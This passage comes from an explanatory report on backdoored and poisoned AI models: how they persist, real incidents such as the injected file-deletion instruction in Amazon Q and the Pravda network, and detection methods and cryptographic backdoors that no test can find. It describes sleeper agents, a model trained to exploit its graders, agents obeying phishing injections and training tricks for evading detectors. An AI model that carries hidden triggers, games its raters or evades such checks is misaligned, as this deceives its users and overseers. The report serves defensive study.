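In other experiments, further training weakened or disabled backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such cases, the researchers decline to say what makes a backdoor last. The backdoor that made a model reproduce an attacker's cryptographic key stopped working in Google's Gemini Nano 1.8B after some further fine-tuning on harmless examples.

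Experiments on other models, some of them larger, mostly find that backdoors survive in part:

- In BadAgent, whose largest model had 13 billion weights, the attack generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data.
- In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, an attack on fine-tuning that several parties carry out together, the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after safety training of the final model.
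- Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a backdoor into four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. After another developer had fine-tuned such a model on private data, whoever had released it could use the backdoor to extract some of that data, merely by sending requests to the finished model.

The last of these is the most awkward for our company. A business worried about a downloaded model might well fine-tune it again on its own invoices, hoping to remove anything harmful. In this attack, that fine-tuning puts data worth stealing into the model.

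I don't think these results contradict each other. Further training changes a behaviour most when the training examples are directly related to it, and clean examples that never contain the trigger are only indirectly related to the backdoor. Some backdoors fade anyway as the weights change, and others don't. The company couldn't tell which had happened, because researchers measure whether a backdoor has weakened by inserting the trigger and counting the bad responses, and the company doesn't know the trigger.

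### From laboratory to world

So far, researchers built all of these backdoors themselves. To keep such experiments apart from real incidents, Matsuoka sorts the evidence about attacks into four levels:

- Level A: researchers deliberately construct an attack and measure it under controlled conditions.
- Level B: a real system or released model behaves in a way that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent or how widespread the problem is.
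- Level C: someone has verified a malicious file in circulation, or the attack has exposed real users' information or damaged a real system.
- Level D: someone asserts a capability or a motive without an observation that others could reproduce.

He adds the rule that Level C evidence for one step of an attack and Level C evidence for another do not amount to Level C evidence for the two together. For example, criminals upload malicious files to model repositories, and researchers can build effective backdoors, but it doesn't follow that criminals have uploaded backdoored weights.

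Malicious model files are well documented. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider a remote command line on any machine that loaded it. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 among more than a million models, or fewer than one in 2,500. These files carried ordinary malicious code that runs when the model is loaded. They are evidence that attackers regard model repositories as a useful way to reach victims, but not evidence of whether any model has hidden behaviour in its weights.

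Attackers have also used add-ons for AI agents. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The researchers confirmed that 157 were malicious and attributed more than half of those to a single actor, who impersonated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Official releases have also been compromised. In July 2025 an attacker used a badly restricted access token to insert an instruction into Amazon's Q Developer extension for a popular code editor. The instruction was for the coding agent to delete the user's local files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0, and only a syntax error in the attacker's code stopped it from running. The incident is Level C because a company distributed a sabotaged AI product to real customers, but the attacker only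 added an instruction to the software package and did not alter the model.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The closest thing to large-scale poisoning of web text may be the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages. The sites republish material from Russian state media and similar sources, and attract few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that they publish more than three million articles a year. It suggested that the sites might really be intended for the crawlers that collect training data, and called the practice “LLM grooming”.

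A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered.

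The gap between a third and a twentieth is probably due largely to the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was pushing, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true. Neither figure shows that the propaganda had entered any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a link to a Pravda article in the reply suggests the chatbot had just found it there. In that case, the remedy is to block the sites from the search results, which doesn't require retraining.

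Showing that the network had poisoned a model would require switching off web search and comparing models trained with and without the network's articles. The network's intention to influence training is also inferred, from its volume of articles and lack of readers, which would make it Level D on Matsuoka's scale. The near-constant result makes such poisoning more plausible than it once seemed, since three million articles is vastly more than 250. But those 250 documents taught a response to a string that appears nowhere else. A model would learn a false claim about a well-known war alongside all the other text about that war, so the number of articles needed could be quite different.

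### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a finding that looks much more like a backdoor. The company had given coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and added details irrelevant to the code, such as where the customer was based. CrowdStrike ran the released weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not explain the results.

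Without any such detail, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentioning other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the Uyghurs and the banned Falun Gong movement, also affected the model's responses. It refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a complete plan in its reasoning.

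A condition unrelated to the task makes the model behave worse, which fits the description of a trigger. CrowdStrike didn't claim that anyone had put it there on purpose. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model had come to associate the sensitive terms with something negative, which then spilled over into its code. Other researchers have seen this kind of spillover, known as emergent misalignment, after training models on some narrow bad behaviour.

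The explanation might be more ordinary: the training data could contain less good code in contexts that mention Tibet, or any unusual detail in a prompt could make the model's code slightly worse. CrowdStrike also tested many combinations of terms and tasks. The largest difference among many is usually partly due to chance, so the typical effect of a sensitive term is probably smaller than the one in the headlines.

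I think the size of the effect also counts against a deliberate backdoor. In the laboratory, backdoors in models of this general kind work more than 90% of the time and are otherwise inactive. An attacker who had planted this one would have raised the rate of vulnerable code only from 19% to 27%, with no control over which flaw appeared or where. Someone may have wanted a weak, deniable effect, but the measurements give no particular reason to believe it.

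Poor results on a security test are weak evidence of deliberate sabotage. Matsuoka reports US government tests of how often agents followed prompt injections. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to send a phishing message in 48% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 3% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also reached 48%, and people don't generally take that as a sign that OpenAI sabotaged it.

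On Matsuoka's scale, the DeepSeek-R1 result would be Level B, a security-relevant behaviour in a released model with no established intent. The intent hardly matters to a company deciding whether to run the code, because a programmer in Lhasa who uses the model gets more vulnerable code than one elsewhere whether or not anyone intended it.

### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor in released weights?

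As far as the public record shows, no widely used model has been deliberately poisoned or backdoored. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. He describes this as a limit of the evidence he reviewed and doesn't claim that no such backdoor exists. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likewise says that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models, although the company would have a commercial reason to report it.

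There are reasons to expect few backdoored models outside the laboratory. An attacker who wants to get into a company's network can upload a file that runs code when it is loaded, or hide an instruction in a document. Either takes less work than planting a backdoor that must survive other people's fine-tuning. A large developer that planted one would also risk its whole business if anyone found the trigger.

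But we should expect to hear little about backdoors even if they were fairly common. A reverse shell makes network connections that security software can notice, whereas a backdoor in an invoice screener produces a wrong approval in the same format as the correct ones. If a supplier used its hidden phrase twice a year, whoever investigated the two false invoices would most likely attribute them to ordinary model errors.

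## Can inspection and testing find a compromised model?

The company in our example could look for a backdoor before it relies on the model. The simplest way is black-box testing, which means sending in requests and reading the replies. Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of the test requests. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company needs about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, where p is the probability that a single test contains it. If one test invoice in 10,000 contains the phrase, that means about 30,000 invoices.

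Someone also has to notice the bad reply. If the backdoor works on 90% of triggered invoices and the tester spots half of the wrong approvals, only 45% of triggered invoices lead to a discovery. The company then needs to test about 67,000 invoices.

An attacker can make p far smaller by choosing a phrase that nobody else would write. A phrase of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possibilities, so random prompts will not find it. A computer trying a billion phrases a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10²³ of them.

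Matsuoka points out that the trigger can depend on things outside the request, such as an agent's permissions or what has built up over several turns of conversation. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore misbehave inside another system. The company should test the model in its real invoice system, though this doesn't reduce the number of possible trigger phrases.

### Searching for the trigger

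A tester who has the weights can search more cleverly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumed the tester knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. A company that worries about wrongly approved invoices is in roughly that position.

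A brute-force search worked best. For each model, the researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the true trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, for some 3.6 million combinations, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A company could test every one-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000, but there are 10 billion possible two-token triggers.

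The other methods used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the probability of a chosen reply. The software repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the reply more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak can produce the same bad behaviour as the trigger, so a search that looks only for that behaviour may stop when it finds one.

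A closely related paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, also reports that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues still see some value in the failed searches, because a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak may have been tampered with. This clue probably wouldn't help with the invoice screener, whose backdoor doesn't involve refusals.

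Searching for any phrase that sharply changes a model's behaviour would not work either, because every model responds to countless harmless phrases in this way. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish through a mechanism much like a backdoor's.

### Recovering triggers from what the model memorized

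Language models memorize some of their training data, and researchers at Microsoft found a way to use this against the attacker. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. Their scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. It works like this:

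1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the software picks each next token.
2. Group similar outputs and look for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Take the recurring strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts, and score what happens inside the model.

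The score combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When a trigger is present, its tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. Another is the entropy of the model's output,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy falls towards zero if the trigger locks the model into one reply. The third signal is how far the output differs from the model's usual output for the same prompt.

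The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, with no clear pattern by size or training method.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The false-alarm test used very few models, so a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

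Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method has more trouble with triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code. The company's programmers have most reason to fear that kind of backdoor. A backdoor in the invoice screener could also be hard to detect, because the screener already puts nearly all its probability on one answer for most ordinary invoices. A trigger that makes it approve a false invoice might barely change the entropy.

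The method also depends on the model having memorized the poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this assumption on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so 512 samples that mirrored the training data would have included about 25 with the trigger. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*.

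The researchers used a single sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so this was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. But even if the model had leaked many poisoned examples, they might not have shared a string for the scanner to find, because the trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways.

### Comparing the model with a clean relative

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with one the tester believes is clean. The company can do this because the stranger started from a large developer's released weights, which the company can also download. Comparing the weights alone would reveal little, since honest fine-tuning also changes them.

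Their method first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't include the trigger. The clean model therefore learns to reproduce the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the remaining differences across the layers:

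s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the two models at layer l for prompt x. A large value means the suspect model is doing something the clean model didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models, and triggered prompts stood out clearly in all of them. A company wouldn't have triggered prompts, so the results for similar but harmless prompts matter more. The researchers had another language model write 518 groups of test prompts without telling it about the backdoors, though they specified a few groups close to the triggers. For the Voldemort model, the group with the largest difference was about Harry Potter in general, which did not set off the backdoor. Someone checking the groups with the largest differences would at least know which subject to investigate.

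This works only if the trigger has a meaning. When the trigger was an arbitrary string, the list showed that someone had interfered with the model's refusals but contained no information about the string.

An attacker who knows about the method can add a penalty during training that keeps the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. In one test on the Voldemort model, this pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding a backdoor from their method ruins the backdoor, but a 48% success rate could still be enough for fraud. A supplier who sends five false invoices would have a 96% chance of getting at least one approved.

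Honest fine-tuning could also cause false alarms. The company's model has had extra training on invoices, so it may differ most from its base model on the documents that matter. Haselhorst and colleagues had a similar problem with a model whose extra training was almost entirely graded coding tasks. They could not separate a hidden habit of cheating from the ordinary effects of that training. The company could include typical invoices among the prompts used for imitation, but it would have to be sure none contained the trigger.

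### Watching the model's activations in use

A detector can also run alongside the model and look for signs that a trigger has just arrived. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a score from the activations h:

score = w · h + b

Researchers fit a probe's parameters, w and b, on examples of two contrasting kinds. In 2024 a group at Anthropic built such probes for models like the sleeper agents that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year. Matsuoka reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

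If a probe this good worked on the invoice screener, it would be very useful. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered invoices and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one invoice in 10,000 had the trigger, a clerk would recheck about 100, half as many as in a random 2% sample, and would almost certainly see the triggered one. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes were fitted on general contrasts that didn't involve the trigger. But the company couldn't check how well its probe worked, because measuring a detection rate requires some triggered inputs and it has none.

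Detecting a trigger is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers built in a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some individual components identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger and had used it to pick those components.

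Switching off the components that detected the trigger often made no difference to the model's behaviour. It worked best in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, where switching off selected components reduced the share of replies in French by up to 79 percentage points. The 79-point reduction required autoencoders trained on data with extra triggered examples. With far fewer of those examples, the largest reduction was 38 points.

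Attackers can also train a model to defeat detectors that read activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared four such detectors on three backdoors in a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. One backdoor responded to a fixed phrase. Another responded when a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer, however it was worded. For the third, the researchers added a training penalty on differences between the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs.

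| Backdoor | AUROC of the four activation detectors | AUROC of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, fully learned | 94–97% | 100% |
| User is a software engineer | 45–76% | 98% |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 37–91% | 100% |

One method makes many small random adjustments to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The method calculates the average correlation between the loss changes for a new input and those for a set of trusted inputs. A low average suggests that the model is processing the new input in an unusual way.

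Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this method should be hard to evade. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it must depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect how the model processes ordinary inputs. However, this argument only describes a tendency. Nobody had trained the third model to hide from this method, so its perfect score on that model doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who had prepared for it. The method also takes much more computation than a probe and requires inputs that the company already knows the model processes normally.

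### Audits by people

People can combine several of these methods and follow up anything odd. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach by training a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever would score well with the automated systems that rated its answers, including exploiting their errors. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and did not find it.

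Our company has the weights but no training data, so its chances would probably be somewhere in between. A good backdoor would also be harder to find than the hidden objective, which affected many ordinary answers, because the backdoor affects none until its trigger appears. Haselhorst and colleagues describe audits of this kind as feasible but labour-intensive, and a small company is unlikely to do one for every model it downloads.

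### Backdoors that appear after the scan

A scan can also miss a backdoor if it runs before the user adapts the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave image-recognition models backdoors that did nothing until a user adapted the model to a new task with visual prompt learning. This method leaves the weights unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels to add around every image. While planting the backdoor, the researchers repeatedly simulated this adaptation on data similar to the user's, so that the backdoor would work only when both the learned border and the attacker's trigger were present.

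Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a backdoor whose trigger worked on 0.10% of images in one test before the model was adapted, the same rate as in a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. Two well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, caught the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. A defence that tries to remove backdoors instead of detecting them suppressed this one but left the model too degraded to use.

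These laboratory attacks on image models worked only if the user followed the attacker's advice on matching the old categories to the new ones. The attacker also needed a fair idea of what the user would do with the model. Still, many companies adapt the models they download, and a seller often knows what a customer wants a model for. Scanning again after the adaptation would at least give the detectors a chance to find the backdoor once it is active.

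### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The largest public effort on this problem was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020, and competing teams built detectors for compromised image-recognition, language and other AI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

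Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick, and it worked best on small models when the teams had other models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that would cause it. It was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, particularly on larger models, but it needs a lot of computing power.

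Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". They consider the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so abstract. Microsoft's scanner, published shortly after the date on their report, avoids searching the whole vocabulary by starting from leaked text. That partly answers the objection for triggers with a fixed wording, but it doesn't help much with abstract triggers, as the single Harry Potter question in 512 samples suggests.

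TrojAI also found that models often develop backdoor-like weaknesses without anyone planting them. A model might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A scanner may therefore flag a model that no one has sabotaged.

If a scan finds something, the company should replace the model rather than try to repair it. Reese and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The teams reduced the threat but could not show that they had eliminated it.

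### How much should a clean scan change the company's mind?

The value of a clean result depends on how often backdoored models also pass:

odds after scan = odds before scan × (share of backdoored models that pass ÷ share of clean models that pass)

Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models (about 12%) with backdoors that gave a fixed reply, and it passed every clean model. A clean result would therefore reduce an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of such a backdoor to about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that a real attacker's backdoor would be as easy to find as the ones Microsoft built for its tests.

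Passing a scan is almost no evidence against a backdoor that the scanner nearly always misses, because a model with that backdoor is about as likely to pass as a clean one. Running several detectors helps if they miss different backdoors. If they all rely on activations, a model trained to evade one may well evade the others.

A clean scan is therefore a good reason to prefer a model over an unscanned one. It doesn't endorse the model's outputs in Biba's sense, because scanning a model doesn't check the queries it later writes. The result also doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned or compressed copy. Better detectors will miss fewer of the kinds of backdoor that researchers know how to build, but cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

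## Are there backdoors that no test could find?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors exist for classifiers, which are models that choose between fixed answers such as "approve" and "flag". As in the tax-screening example, a dishonest trainer hands over a finished model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

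### A trigger that only the attacker can make

A digital signature is a string of bits that someone computes from a message with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

The attacker starts with an ordinary model and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The check treats each input as two parts, a message m and a string z. On an invoice, m might be the supplier, date and amount, and z a long reference number that has no bearing on the ordinary decision. The altered model then follows a simple rule:

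- if z is a valid signature of m, give the answer the attacker chose;
- otherwise, give the original model's answer.

To get a false invoice approved, the attacker replaces the reference number with a signature of the rest of the invoice.

The altered model's outputs differ from the original's only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who only sends requests and reads the replies would therefore have to forge a signature to notice a difference. Any fast testing procedure that could do this would also break the signature scheme.

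A long random phrase is also practically impossible to guess, but it stops being secret once someone sees it on an invoice. With signatures, every invoice needs a different string. Someone who intercepts a false invoice can't reuse its signature on an invoice for another amount, and collecting more of them doesn't help in signing a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

### What "undetectable" means

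Suppose a testing procedure T receives a model that is either clean or backdoored, and has to decide which. Its advantage is

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)|

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n as the key length n grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Trying every key isn't efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

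The signature backdoor is undetectable in the black-box sense, where T can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

A company that rents access to a model can test it only in this black-box way. A dishonest provider could put the signature check in its server software, and no set of test requests would expose it.

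Our company downloaded the weights, so it could look for the signature check in them. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone reading the weights, but they showed that a network only four layers deep can verify some kinds of signature, so the check would be a small addition to a large model. Someone who found it still couldn't produce a trigger.

The company can't count on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor either. Most natural versions of the signature check survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a network at roughly the same size, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights. The company would probably notice that version, because fine-tuning would have no effect.

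### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, because T receives the model with all its weights. The attacker can't add a visible checking mechanism, and the weights have to look as if honest training produced them. For most networks, nobody can describe mathematically what honestly trained weights look like, so backdoored weights have no precise standard to match.

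Goldwasser and colleagues got around this by choosing two simple networks whose designers draw the first layer of weights at random and never train it. In one of these, called random Fourier features, the model's answer is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The vectors gᵢ come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the numbers bᵢ are also random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by half a turn:

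cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

Along the direction of k, the altered gᵢ fall into thin, evenly spaced bands, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". To someone who doesn't know the direction, the gᵢ look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on those problems being hard.

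The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A customer could check that the trainer used the right data and followed every step of the algorithm, and still receive a backdoored model.

The other network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker makes its random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Finding such a direction is called sparse PCA, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do it when the extra variation is small enough.

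### Does the construction work in practice?

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python libraries and no special cryptographic software. Their model took 64 numbers as input and had 1,200 cosine terms. It was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the secret key changed 86.9% of its answers, and a better choice of parameters raised this to more than 99%.

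Six statistical checks on the weights and outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. The checks also found none between two clean models, as they should, but that doesn't show whether they would catch a badly hidden backdoor. Collins and colleagues also note that they chose sizes for convenience and that the hardness assumption may not hold for networks this small.

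Their results also show a weakness in the attack. A random fake key changed 49% of the answers, so an outsider who tried five random shifts would have about a 97% chance of flipping the answer at least once, if each try is independent. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make this criticism more generally in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs for the 2022 cosine network than the key provides, so even if the backdoor is impossible to detect, it gives its owner little advantage over a determined outsider.

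Anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can also recover the key k by subtracting one from the other, and k works on every other input. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Deeper networks

Three papers from 2026 extend the idea to networks more like those in use. Bogdanov and colleagues have the strongest proof, but it covers an unusual kind of backdoor that makes a model treat two different inputs as nearly the same.

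Their networks can have many layers, but the first must multiply the input by a random matrix A that turns n numbers into a smaller number m and never changes during training. The attacker picks a secret vector z made up of +1s and −1s, then draws the rows of A at random from those that make Az very small. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so they give almost the same output. The attacker could use this to stop a model from detecting a change, but the change must always be z.

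Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely detect this backdoor. An honestly drawn matrix almost always has vectors like z too, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted it. The attacker's method slightly favours matrices with many such vectors, which gives even the best possible tester an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When the matrix compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, that limit is roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

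Only the attacker knows z. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, if lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find a pair of inputs that collide nearly as closely. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that never stretch or shrink differences too much. It doesn't cover the company's language model, which has a trained first layer.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with image classifiers that somebody has already trained. They leave most of the network alone and change some columns of weights in the last few layers:

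new column = w + η + ξs

Here w is the original column, η is random noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and ξ is a random number. The trigger, a faint pattern added to the image, pushes the network's internal values along s and towards the attacker's chosen answer. The noise hides the ξs term, and distinguishing w + η + ξs from w + η is as hard as sparse PCA.

The proof therefore compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that honest training doesn't produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noisy copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, so a sound detector has to accept it. Their argument is reasonable when the defender has only the suspect file, but a defender who also has the original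 could compare the two and reject any copy with unexplained changes.

The experiments differ from the proof in a more serious way. On one standard set of photographs, adding Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor reduced a ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 86.8% to 78.3%. The noisy copy stayed at 86.8%, so measuring accuracy would often distinguish the two. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow wider, and this network evidently wasn't wide enough for it to apply. A vision transformer, a more recent design, lost only 0.2 percentage points on the same photographs, and its trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

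Eggen and colleagues build backdoors from directions that the network has already learned. They find the direction in an image classifier's internal values that separates, say, deer from horses, then strengthen it in the weights. They tested this on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and their triggers changed the answer in 85% to 100% of cases on average. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that missed the BadBone backdoors, missed these too.

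They conjecture that nobody can reliably detect the change, but they have no proof. The secret direction isn't random, so a capable tester could estimate it. The planted change sometimes made little difference. A trigger for making the model label cars as trucks already worked on 91% of images in the clean transformer, compared with 95% in the backdoored one. For one pair of blood-cell types, though, the rate rose from 0% to 89%.

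### What about language models?

Researchers have proposed two cryptographic backdoors for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one from 2024 that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals very little about how it works. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, meaning that even someone with full access to the model's weights can't feasibly detect it, but the method is far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also requires the clean models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't have.

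Draguns and colleagues build a backdoor into a transformer's weights using cryptographic functions. Even someone with the weights can't feasibly trigger it without the key. But Eggen and colleagues note that the backdoor isn't fully white-box undetectable, so someone inspecting the weights might still notice that the model contains something unusual.

Neither result shows whether someone could take an ordinary language model, such as the one our company downloaded, and add a backdoor that nobody could detect from the weights.

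### Is an attacker who controls only the data weaker?

All the attackers described so far choose weights or random numbers directly. Someone who can only contribute training examples has to rely on the training algorithm to create the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits what such an attacker can do.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker labels some examples according to V, and the model trains on them. If the attack succeeds, the model reacts to triggers it has never seen and ignores other inputs, so it has in effect learned V from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a copy of V, with the same expected error rate as the attacker's backdoor.

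This means an attacker cannot use such examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check is designed to be. A defender with enough labelled examples can learn any rule an attacker plants this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and a list x was a trigger if

(w · x) mod 1024 ≥ 512

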